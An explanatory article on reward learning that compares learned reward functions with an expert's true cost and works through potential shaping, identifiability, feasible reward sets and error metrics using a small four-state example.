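# How far a learned reward function departs from an expert's cost, and what the error means for the trained policy

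## What is being compared when a learned reward is set against an expert's cost?

Reward learning uses machine learning to infer a numerical score for behaviour, called a reward, from what people do or prefer. Engineers use it for tasks whose goal they can recognise but cannot easily write down, such as merging into motorway traffic or telling a good story. They then train an agent, such as a robot controller, game player or language model, to score as highly as it can, so any mistake in the reward becomes part of the training. It therefore matters how far the learned reward departs from what the expert wanted, and how much of that departure shows up in the agent's behaviour.

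### States, costs and policies

Nearly all of this work models the task as a Markov decision process. At each timestep the agent is in a state, such as a position and a speed, and takes an action. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state based only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each step. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the environment fixes the states, actions and transitions, while a designer has to supply the reward.

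Cost is reward with the sign flipped. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) minimises expected cost in one chapter and maximises expected reward in the next, but the underlying problem is the same. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes the two as mirror formulations. The expert's cost is the function researchers suppose the expert minimises, and the true reward is its negative. The learned reward is the function the learner recovers.

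A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. The return of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) is the discounted sum of its rewards, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. Regret is the true return that an agent loses by following a policy that is not optimal. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) apply regret to learned rewards. They take the policy that is optimal for the learned reward, calculate its expected return under the true reward, and subtract this from the highest expected return possible under the true reward.

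The last definition is occupancy, the discounted share of time that a policy π spends in each state:

$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define it over state-action pairs and leave out the factor 1 − γ, so that their version sums to 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1. Either way, a policy's expected total cost is a weighted sum. With the share version, where the cost $c(s)$ depends only on the state, it is

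$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,c(s)$$

A mistake about a state's cost distorts a policy's score in proportion to the time the policy spends in that state, so the mistake doesn't affect the score of a policy that never enters it.

### Recovering a reward from demonstrations or preferences

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The learner receives trajectories from the expert and looks for a reward that would explain them. Most algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward's parameters and improving a policy under the adjusted reward until both settle. One widely used version does not require a perfect expert. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, assume that the expert produces a trajectory τ with probability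 proportional to exp(−c(τ)), where c(τ) is its total cost, so a trajectory whose cost is one unit higher is about 2.7 times less likely. Fitting lowers the learned cost along the demonstrated trajectories and raises it along others that the learner samples for comparison.

An expert's demonstrations don't determine a unique reward. Arora and Doshi (2018) note in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so it fits any demonstrations. Extra assumptions rule out the most trivial candidates, but some ambiguity remains. In the usual setting, where the expert acts with some randomness, demonstrations from a single environment narrow the reward down only to a family specific to that environment. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations under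 as few as two sufficiently different transition rules can remove this ambiguity.

Ho and Ermon ask why one should learn a cost at all if the aim is to imitate the expert. The usual answer is that a learned cost can transfer to new situations. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. If it has copied a driver's turns, it has no basis for choosing at an intersection the driver never reached, but it can still choose if it has learned to prefer roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs. Transfer also makes accuracy more important, because it relies on the learned reward in places where the expert left no evidence.

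Preferences help where people can judge a behaviour but cannot perform it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips from Atari games and simulated robots, each clip one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They modelled the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, which is close kin to chess ratings:

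$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp\sum \hat r(\sigma^1)}{\exp\sum \hat r(\sigma^1) + \exp\sum \hat r(\sigma^2)}$$

Here $\hat r$ is the learned reward, and each sum runs over the steps of one clip. If the totals for two clips differ by one unit, the model assigns a 73% probability to a person choosing the clip with the higher total. Training adjusts $\hat r$ until these probabilities fit the recorded answers. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the current $\hat r$, and new clips come from its behaviour. Since there are no demonstrations, "the expert's cost" means the function behind the judge's choices, if there is one.

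### When there is a true cost to compare with

Measuring the error requires both the learned reward and the expert's cost, and the expert's cost is often unavailable outside simulation. In part of their work, Christiano and colleagues used a synthetic judge, a program that always preferred the clip with more of the task's built-in reward. They hid that reward from the learner and used it to score the trained agent. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) uses the same method for three aircraft-handling tasks, but cautions that a perfectly rational judge is not a realistic model of a person. Synthetic demonstrators are unrealistic in much the same way. Real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and the learner's features miss things that the expert cared about, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses. A small error against a synthetic expert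 is therefore a result on an easier problem than learning from a real one.

The other option is a stand-in for the truth, built from a lot of human data. Gleave and colleagues suggest this for benchmarks: fit one reward function to a large human data set, then treat it as the true reward when judging methods that learn from different or smaller data. In language-model research Gao and colleagues introduced a similar set-up in 2023, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. A large "gold" reward model takes the place of the human judges, and a smaller model learns to imitate it. (The vocabulary is a trap here. Gleave and colleagues call the stand-in for the truth a "proxy", whereas in the language-model work the proxy is the learned reward under test.)

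One such stand-in is the judge in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. On pairs held out of training, the judge agreed with the votes 79% of the time. They treat it as a learned anchor, not as a measure of human writing quality, and warn that agreement on stories by people does not establish that its verdicts are reliable on stories a model writes later, after training. Even a precise calculation of the distance from a learned reward to this judge gives only the distance to a model of Reddit votes.

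When the expert is a human and there is no stand-in, nobody observes the cost. Christiano and colleagues had no reward function for scoring the backflip they taught a simulated robot, so they had to rely on human judgement and videos. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) still guarantee that their algorithm's policy performs close to the expert under the expert's own unknown reward, although the algorithm may never recover that reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights of bounded size. If a policy has nearly the same discounted feature totals as the expert, it earns nearly the same return under every such set of weights, including the true one. An agent's performing like the expert is therefore weak evidence that the reward behind it is accurate.

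*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) argues that reward learning is useful precisely where nobody can specify the true reward, so measuring a learned reward's distance from a known true reward gives, on its own, little insight into accuracy in the real world. That seems right for any particular reward in use. Benchmarks with a known cost can still show how a method goes wrong, and a very small benchmark is enough to show the most important failures.

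### Four states and one mistake

An example world has four states, A, B, G and X. The agent starts in A and can move to B or X. From B it moves to the goal, G. Both G and X are absorbing, which means an agent that enters either stays there. The true cost is 1 for every timestep in A, B or X and 0 for every timestep in G. This is a standard cost for tasks where an agent should reach a goal quickly (Gammelli and colleagues use it in an exercise about a drone near a storm). The discount factor is 0.9.

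The expert goes through B to G, at a total cost of 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The route into X has a total cost of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose a learner recovers a cost, L1, that is correct everywhere except in X, where it is −1.

| State | True cost | Learned cost L1 | Occupancy, expert | Occupancy, agent trained on L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 |
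| G | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| X | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.90 |

Under L1 the expert's route still costs 1.9, but the route into X costs 1 − 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = −8. An agent that trains successfully on L1 goes to X and stays there. Its true cost is 10 and its regret is 8.1, the most that any policy can lose in this world. L1 is exact at every timestep the expert visits, so more demonstrations of the same route would not reveal the error. The same failure occurs with any learned cost below 0.1 in X, because the route into X then looks cheaper than the expert's.

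A learner that knew the transitions and computed the best policy under L1 would reject L1, because the expert's own choice would be suboptimal under it. A method can still produce L1 when its data include nothing about X, for instance when people label only the states along the expert's route or compare clips that never show X. The method of Finn and colleagues can make the same error if none of its contrast samples enters X, because the cost of X is then missing from the objective it minimises. They reduce this risk by sampling increasingly from regions where the current learned cost is low, which include X if its cost is wrongly low. Christiano and colleagues reduce it in a similar way by collecting clips during training, since an agent that has moved into X soon produces clips of X.

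The pointwise error of L1, the difference between learned and true cost at a single state, has magnitude 2 at X and 0 at every other state. We must specify three things before we can use these errors to judge L1.

It must fix which differences count. A learned cost of 2 in A, B and X and 0 in G is wrong in three states out of four and does no harm, because doubling every cost leaves the ranking of policies as it was. (Potential shaping, a less obvious change that can alter the reward at every step, also leaves the optimal policies alone.)

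A comparison between a learned reward and an expert's cost must specify where to sample the differences. The average size of the error in the learned reward L1 is 0 when weighted by the expert's occupancy, but 1.8 when weighted by the occupancy of the agent trained on L1.

The comparison must also specify how to summarize the errors. With the four states weighted equally, the largest error is 2, the mean is 0.5, and the share of states in error is a quarter. An error given as a fraction of timesteps is also a share, so it stays at a quarter whether the learned cost of X is −1 or −1,000. Training a new agent on L1 and scoring it by the true cost gives another figure, 8.1.

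## Why can a reward that is wrong at every timestep still be right?

Training uses a reward only to compare policies by their expected returns, so the reward at a single timestep matters only through its effect on those returns. A learned reward can therefore differ from the true one at every timestep and still produce the right behaviour, provided the errors shift every policy's expected return by the same amount or scale them all by the same positive factor.

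### Harmless changes

Positive scaling, $R_2 = kR_1$ with $k > 0$, multiplies every return by $k$. A constant shift, $R_2 = R_1 + k$, adds $k/(1-\gamma)$ to every return if the task never ends. Neither changes which of two policies is better.

For potential shaping, choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential. Whenever an action $a$ takes the agent from a state $s$ to a next state $s'$, increase the reward $R_1(s,a,s')$ by the amount

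$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over the first $n$ steps of a trajectory, the added terms sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The step into $s_1$ contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the step out of it contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and the terms for every later state cancel in the same way. As $n$ grows, $\gamma^n$ shrinks to zero, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does afterwards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) use this argument in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* to show that shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state. Skalse and Abate (2022) note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a constant shift is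 a special case, since giving every state the potential $-k/(1-\gamma)$ adds exactly $k$ to the reward at each step.

The same formula works for costs. In the four-state world, we can assign potentials of 10 to A, 20 to B, 30 to G and −10 to X, then add the shaping terms to the true cost.

| Transition | True cost | Added by shaping | Shaped cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 | 9 |
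| B to G | 1 | 0.9 × 30 − 20 = 7 | 8 |
| G to G | 0 | 0.9 × 30 − 30 = −3 | −3 |
| A to X | 1 | 0.9 × (−10) − 10 = −19 | −18 |
| X to X | 1 | 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 | 2 |

Shaping changes the cost of every transition by at least 1, and the move from A to X now has a cost of −18, compared with 9 for the expert's first move. But the total cost of the expert's route is now 9 + 0.9 × 8 − 0.81 × 3/(1 − 0.9) = −8.1, and that of the route into X is −18 + 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 0. The true totals were 1.9 and 10. Both have fallen by 10, the potential of A, so the gap is still 8.1 and an agent trained on the shaped cost follows the expert. An agent trained on the learned cost L1 went to X, even though L1 was right in three of the four states.

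The cancellation works only over the whole trajectory, so it is easy to break by accident. Suppose the simulator ends the episode when the agent reaches G, so the agent never receives the −3 per step it would have received there. The expert's route then costs 9 + 7.2 = 16.2 while the route into X still costs 0, which reverses the ranking. Skalse and colleagues rule this out by requiring the potential to be zero at terminal states.

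Comparisons of short clips, like those Christiano and colleagues collected, can expose a difference between the true cost and the shaped cost that no demonstration reveals. Under the true cost, the single steps from A to B and from A to X both cost 1, so a judge who follows that cost has no preference between them. Under the shaped cost, they differ by 27. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of trajectory fragments determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, if the answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The result depends heavily on the judge's mistakes, because how often a judge picks the worse fragment indicates how close the two are. A judge who never errs reveals only the order of the fragments, which may not be enough to find the best policy in environments with chance outcomes.

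The remaining harmless change is redistribution over next states. It alters what the agent receives for each outcome of an action while keeping the expected amount the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_2(s,a,s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_1(s,a,s')\big]$$

If an action sends a robot left or right with equal probability, a reward of 0 for both outcomes is equivalent to +100 for left and −100 for right, because both average to 0. Transitions that never happen, such as the one from B to X in the four-state world, can carry any reward. A reward that depends only on the state and the action can't be redistributed across outcomes, because it is the same for all of them.

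### Close in value, opposite in rank

Two cost functions can be close in every state and still lead to opposite behaviour. Multiplying the true cost by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two functions that differ by at most 0.002 in any state, yet an agent that minimises the first takes the expert's route and an agent that minimises the second heads for X. Multiplying the true cost by 1,000 is a far larger change, but it is as harmless as doubling it. A pointwise error of 0.002 therefore means little unless one knows how large the true reward is. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, reject the ordinary distance between two reward functions because it can be small when the resulting behaviour is opposite and large when the behaviour is the same.

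Skalse and Abate give a complete list of the differences to ignore when comparing rewards. For an environment with finitely many states and actions, all of the states reachable, they prove that two rewards put all policies, including bad and random ones, in the same order exactly when some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution turns one reward into the other. The result is useful because any difference outside this list changes how some pair of policies compares. The *STARC* paper builds on it to decide which rewards should be at distance zero, which is usually achieved by reducing each reward to a canonical form before comparing.

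### The best policy here, and the best policy elsewhere

Often one cares only about the best policy, which is a weaker demand. Two rewards share their optimal policies when some function ψ of the state satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s')\big] \le \psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under $R_1$. Here ψ acts as the new value of each state. The best actions have to attain it, and the others can fall short by any amount.

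A learned reward that preserves the optimal policy can still rank the other policies wrongly. Suppose the example world has a fifth state, Y, which is also absorbing and reachable from A, with a true cost of 0.5 per step. Going to Y costs 5.5 in total, better than X at 10 and worse than the expert's 1.9. A learned cost of 5 per step in Y raises that total to 46. The best route still runs through B, so the optimal policy is unchanged, but X now looks far better than Y. An agent that fails to find the route through B, or finds it closed, will wrongly choose X over Y. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues suggest preserving the whole order of policies because practical training often stops short of the optimum.

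Everything so far also assumes that the agent will act in the environment where the two rewards were compared. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows that potential shaping and positive scaling are safe under any transition rule, while any other change can produce a suboptimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment. Redistribution is therefore safe only in the original environment. If the robot with the ±100 rewards moves to a floor where it slips left 60% of the time, an action truly worth 0 appears to be worth 20. Even a slight change in the slip probabilities can cause the same error, because the data don't limit the size of the rewards that cancel. If the robot slips left 50.1% of the time and right 49.9%, rewards of ±10,000 also make the action appear to be worth 20.

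Shaping still preserves the optimal policy if the transitions change, but not if the discount factor does. In the shaped example, with a discount factor of 0.87 instead of 0.9, the expert's route costs about −1.5 and the route into X about −4.6, so the agent goes to X. Under the true cost, also discounted at 0.87, the expert's route would still have the lower cost, at 1.87 against 7.7.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove both observations for the three standard models of an expert, one perfectly optimal and two that choose with some randomness. Under any of these models, if the transition rule changes at all, even unlimited demonstrations leave open a set of rewards that includes pairs as far apart as two rewards can be on the *STARC* measure. The same holds if the discount factor changes, except in environments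 where actions don't affect what happens next. These are worst-case results. The data permit a disastrous reward, but a sensible algorithm may not choose it, and the result about transitions depends on allowing rewards that vary with the next state. Still, agreement in the training environment alone seems insufficient to justify using a learned reward in another one.

### Every reward that fits the expert

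One response to the ambiguity is to stop looking for a single reward and estimate the whole set of candidates. The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study it for tasks of $H$ steps without discounting, with rewards between −1 and 1. They start from an explicit description. A reward within those limits is feasible exactly when, at each step $h$,

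$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_{h+1}(s')\big] - A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the expert never takes } a \text{ in } s \text{ at step } h]$$

for some function $V$, equal to zero after the last step, and some non-negative $A$. The terms in $V$ are potential shaping applied to a reward of zero, up to redistribution. The last term is a penalty of any size on actions the expert avoids. So a perfectly optimal expert reveals which actions are no better than its own, and nothing about how much worse they are.

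Measuring the error of an estimated set takes a distance between sets. Metelli and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance. For each reward in one set, find the nearest reward in the other, where the distance between two rewards is their largest difference at any state, action and step. Do this in both directions and report the worst case:

$$\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{R},\hat{\mathcal{R}}) = \max\Big\{\sup_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\inf_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal{R}}} d(r,\hat r),\ \sup_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal{R}}}\inf_{r\in\mathcal{R}} d(r,\hat r)\Big\}$$

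An error of 0.1 means that every reward in the estimated set is within 0.1 of some truly feasible reward, and every truly feasible reward is within 0.1 of some reward in the estimated set. A reward picked from the estimated set can still be more than 0.1 from the expert's. Even an error of zero leaves all of the original ambiguity about which feasible reward is the expert's.

The estimate is expensive all the same. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, Metelli and colleagues prove that any algorithm that achieves error ε with probability at least 1 − δ needs, on some problem of that size, an expected number of samples of order

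$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right)$$

If the transition rule is the same at every step, $H^2$ replaces $H^3$ in the bound. With the theorem's constants, a problem with ten states, four actions and twenty steps requires about 134,000 samples at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, or about 13,000 if the transition rule doesn't change. Halving ε quadruples either figure. Both figures assume a favorable setting in which the learner can query any state and action and already knows the expert's policy, so it uses all its samples to learn the transitions. The bound is close to the best possible, since a simple algorithm that samples every state, action and step equally often matches it up to logarithmic factors.

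Assumptions that shrink the feasible set of rewards can also make it less stable. If the reward must depend only on the state, as in the four-state world, a tiny error in the transition probabilities can change the feasible set a lot. In one example, the expert's action leads to a good state with probability just over one half. An estimate just under one half reverses the inequality that the two outcomes' rewards must satisfy, and the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets is then at least 1, however small the error.

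### Choosing one reward by convention

Economists have long handled the same ambiguity by normalising, which means adding a condition that only one of the candidate rewards satisfies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises the practice in a method named GenPQR. It assumes an expert who chooses actions with softmax probabilities, so that better actions are more likely but no action is ruled out. The user supplies a reference distribution over actions, μ, and a function $g$ of the state, and requires

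$$\sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a) = g(s)$$

in every state. If μ puts all its weight on one action and $g$ is zero, this is the classical anchor: doing nothing, say, earns zero. If μ is uniform and $g$ is zero, the rewards in each state sum to zero.

The method rests on a neat observation. The logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities, used as a reward, already explains the expert's behaviour perfectly. Every other explanation has the form

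$$r(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s) + c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[c(s')\big]$$

for some function $c$, which is potential shaping again. Substituting this into the constraint gives an equation that determines $c$ completely when γ is below 1. In practice GenPQR first fits a classifier that predicts the expert's actions. It then estimates $Q$, the long-run value of each action when μ makes all later choices and $\log\pi - g$ serves as the reward. The recovered reward is $Q$ minus its μ-average in that state, plus $g$.

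If an expert facing a one-step decision picks the first of two actions 73% of the time, the log-probabilities differ by 1. Anchoring the second action at zero gives rewards of 1 and 0, while the sum-to-zero rule gives 0.5 and −0.5. Each convention gives a unique answer, but we can't tell from the behaviour which one is the expert's. The choice doesn't matter for comparing policies in the same environment with the same discount factor, because every candidate reward gives the same difference in value between any two policies. The plain log-probabilities are enough for that. The normalisation matters when someone interprets the individual numbers or uses the reward under new dynamics. In those cases, a wrong anchor gives a precise but wrong reward.

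The choice of reference action, or anchor, also affects the estimation error. The error bound includes the square root of the largest ratio between μ's probability of an action and the expert's, so an anchor that the expert takes 1% of the time multiplies the bound by 10. In simulations with 200 trajectories and an anchor that made up 16% of actions, GenPQR had a mean squared reward error of 0.91, against 2.60 for its predecessor DeepPQR, which has a stage that learns only from the anchor's transitions. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common anchor, the errors were closer, at 0.60 and 0.70. The anchor's true reward was zero in these simulations, so they test how well the methods estimate the normalised reward only when the normalisation is true.

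### Acting on what stays unknown

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask what to do without resolving the ambiguity. Each piece of feedback, whether a demonstration or a comparison, restricts the true reward to a set, and the feasible set $\mathcal{R}$ is the intersection of these sets. The user then expresses the reward's intended use as a loss $\mathcal{L}(r,x)$, which measures how bad it would be to choose $x$ if $r$ were the true reward. For planning, $x$ is a policy and the loss is its regret.

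Most existing methods pick some reward from the feasible set and optimise as if it were the true one, with no estimate of what happens if it isn't. Lazzati and Metelli choose the $x$ whose worst loss over the whole set is smallest, and report that loss:

$$\min_x\,\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\,\mathcal{L}(r,x)$$

They call this value the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. Suppose the road through B is closed and the agent must choose between X and Y, about which the expert's route revealed nothing. If the feasible set allows either one to be better by up to 9 units of return, committing to either risks a regret of 9. Choosing between them with equal probability limits the worst expected regret to 4.5, and no policy can guarantee less. If 4.5 is too much, the user knows to collect more feedback before deploying a policy.

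The earlier approach of Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues gives only a yes-or-no answer on whether all the candidate rewards are equivalent for the task. A number is more helpful when they are nearly equivalent. But the guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the feasible set, and a wrong model of how the expert behaves can exclude it. Preparing for the worst candidate may also be too cautious when that candidate is implausible. Lazzati and Metelli accept this because they assume no probabilities over the candidates. When the task is to output a reward, the safest choice under their method is a kind of centre of the feasible set. This centre need not belong to the set, so the reward with the smallest worst-case error may fail to explain the expert's behaviour.

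## What does an error given as a fraction of timesteps say?

When researchers know the expert's cost, they can compare the learned reward with it at each timestep and report how often the two disagree. An error of 5% means that the learned reward is close enough to the true one on 95% of the sampled timesteps. The figure doesn't measure how wrong the reward is on the other 5%, and it can change a great deal depending on which timesteps are sampled and what counts as "close enough".

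### One set of errors, several summaries

Draw $n$ timesteps from the coverage distribution, which is whatever distribution supplies the states or transitions for the comparison. Write $e_i = \hat r_i - r_i$ for the pointwise error at timestep $i$. The usual summaries are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |e_i|, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2, \qquad \text{largest error} = \max_i |e_i|$$

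where MAE is the mean absolute error and MSE the mean squared error. The fraction-of-timesteps error needs one more ingredient, a tolerance η, below which a difference doesn't count:

$$F(\eta) = \frac{\text{number of timesteps with } |e_i| > \eta}{n}$$

These summaries can rank the same two learned rewards in opposite orders. In the four-state world, L1 is exact except in X, where its cost is −1 instead of 1. A second learned cost, L2, is slightly wrong everywhere, with costs of 1.2 in A and B, 0.2 in G and 0.8 in X. With the four states weighted equally, the errors are as follows.

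| | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mean squared error | 1 | 0.04 |
| Largest error | 2 | 0.2 |
| Fraction wrong, tolerance 0.1 | 25% | 100% |
| Fraction wrong, tolerance 0.3 | 25% | 0% |

An agent trained on L2 follows the expert, because the expert's route costs 3.9 under L2 and the route into X costs 8.4. An agent trained on L1 goes into X. Yet at a tolerance of 0.1, the fraction of timesteps in error is four times as high for L2 as for L1, even though only L1 leads to disaster.

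One remedy is to report the fraction at every tolerance. Bi and Bennett (2003) proposed this in *Regression Error Characteristic Curves* for regression models, which predict a number from data. They plot the share of points within the tolerance, 1 − F(η), against the tolerance η. For L1 the curve stays at 75% until the tolerance reaches 2, where it jumps to 100%. For L2 it stays at zero until it jumps to 100% at 0.2. The area between the curve and the 100% line is the mean absolute error, which is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 for L1 and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 for L2. The average error can therefore be calculated from the whole curve but not from a single point on it. Bi and Bennett note that the better model depends on the modeller's goals, since one model may fit nearly all points loosely while another fits most points closely and a few very badly.

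### From an average to a fraction and back

A known mean absolute error does limit the fraction. Each timestep that counts as wrong adds more than η to the total error, so

$$F(\eta) \le \frac{\text{MAE}}{\eta}$$

If the mean absolute error is 0.02 and the tolerance 0.1, at most 20% of timesteps can be wrong.

Going the other way requires a limit on the errors. Timesteps within the tolerance contribute at most η each, and the others at most $M$, the largest possible error. Therefore

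$$\text{MAE} \le \eta + F(\eta)\,M$$

Suppose 1% of timesteps are wrong at a tolerance of 0.1. If both rewards always lie between −1 and 1, then $M = 2$ and the mean absolute error is at most 0.12. If the learned reward can instead range from −100 to 100, then $M = 101$ and the bound rises to 1.11, which is larger than any true reward. A neural network's output often has no built-in limit, in which case the fraction doesn't bound the mean error unless someone clips the output to a known range. Neither inequality bounds regret, which also depends on which states the trained policy visits.

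### What studies report

Reward learning appears to have no standard measure called the fraction-of-timesteps error. When the true reward or cost is known, studies tend to average the errors or compare behaviour. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022), for example, recovers a constraint function (a cost for behaviour the expert avoids) and reports its mean squared error over a uniform grid of states and actions, which gives states that are never visited the same weight as those the expert visits most.

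Counting wrong rewards regardless of size has a precedent in theory. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that can observe the reward of one state from several others, with at most $q$ of those observations wrong. If the agent observes it from more than $2q$ states, a majority vote gives the true reward, however large the errors are. A count is enough there because the agent can compare several observations of the same reward. A learned reward function normally outputs only one value for each transition, so a wrong value can't be corrected this way.

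### Choices that change the figure

The tolerance is in the units of the reward, so, like a pointwise error, it means little without the scale of the true reward. Bi and Bennett scale their plots by the errors of a null model, a constant equal to the average of the data, and the same comparison is useful for rewards. In the four-state world, a constant cost of 0.75 is off by 0.25 in A, B and X and by 0.75 in G. At a tolerance of 0.3 it is wrong in a quarter of the states, like L1, even though a constant cost can't distinguish between policies. The problem gets worse when rewards are rare. If a task pays 1 on 1% of timesteps and 0 on the rest, a learned reward of zero everywhere is wrong on only 1% of timesteps.

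Harmless differences of scale and offset can instead make the fraction too high. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recovers the reward of a 100-state grid up to a constant shift. With any tolerance smaller than that shift, the recovered reward would count as wrong on every timestep. It is therefore sensible to fit a positive scale $a$ and an offset $b$ before counting the errors of $a\hat r + b$. Rescaling the learned reward rather than the true one keeps the tolerance in the true reward's units.

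The fraction also depends on how $a$ and $b$ are fitted. Ordinary least squares minimises the squared error, so a single large mistake can shift the whole fit. For L1, with the states weighted equally, it gives $a ≈ 0.09$ and $b ≈ 0.73$. The errors become 0.18 in A and B, 0.73 in G and 0.36 in X, and the fraction at a tolerance of 0.1 rises from 25% to 100%. Choosing $a$ and $b$ to minimise the fraction brings it back to 25%. Anyone reporting the fraction should name the fitting rule and, ideally, fit $a$ and $b$ on one sample and compute the fraction on another.

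Potential shaping can also move errors between timesteps without changing any policy's ranking. If L1 is shaped with a potential of −20 in X and zero in every other state, staying in X costs −1 + 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 1, which is correct, while moving from A to X costs 1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17 instead of 1. The route into X still costs −8 in total, so the agent still goes there and loses just as much. But the reward is now wrong on one timestep per episode instead of nearly all of them. A procedure that removes shaping by minimizing the fraction of wrong timesteps would find this version and make L1 look much better than it is.

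Discounting determines how much that one timestep counts. If every timestep of a 1,000-step episode has equal weight, the faulty first move is an error of 0.1%. If timestep $t$ has weight $\gamma^t$, as it does in the return, the same move is an error of about 10% at γ = 0.9. Equal weights are simpler and more common in data sets, but they give less weight to early mistakes, which can affect everything that follows.

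The fraction of timesteps in error varies most with whose timesteps are sampled. For the original, unshaped L1, with any tolerance below 2, it ranges from 0% to almost 100% depending on that choice.

| Timesteps sampled | Fraction wrong | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's | 0% | 0 |
| A sample in which X makes up 5% | 5% | 0.1 |
| Random policy's, discounted | 45% | 0.9 |
| Those of the agent trained on L1, discounted | 90% | 1.8 |
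| The same agent's first 100, equally weighted | 99% | 1.98 |

The random policy picks B or X with equal probability. The 5% in the second row is the share of the sample that lies in X, so doubling the number of X states in the sample would double the error without changing the reward. Most of these samples also don't represent the agent that the learned reward will produce, which doesn't exist until after training.

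To cover slightly more of the environment, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) measures the distance between learned and true rewards on samples from a softened expert, which sometimes takes worse actions. This helps only if the softened expert reaches the places where the learned reward is wrong.

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, researchers fitted a reward directly to the true reward's values, which should be easier than learning from noisy human data. The learned reward closely matched the true one on transitions from CoinFlipGoal, the environment that supplied the training data, but had significantly different values on other transitions. It seemed to depend only on the image of the next state, which is not enough to compute the true reward. Agents trained on it still earned almost the same return as agents trained on the true reward, both in CoinFlipGoal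 and in a second environment, TwoGoals. The researchers note that this was partly luck, because in an environment with an object that destroys the goal, the learned reward would lead the agent to that object and the true return would be zero.

### Estimating the fraction from a sample

Nobody can check every timestep in a large environment, so the fraction is an estimate. If $k$ of $n$ independent timesteps exceed the tolerance, the estimate is $\hat p = k/n$, and the textbook 95% confidence interval is

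$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With 50 errors in 1,000 timesteps, the estimate is 5% and the interval runs from about 3.6% to 6.4%.

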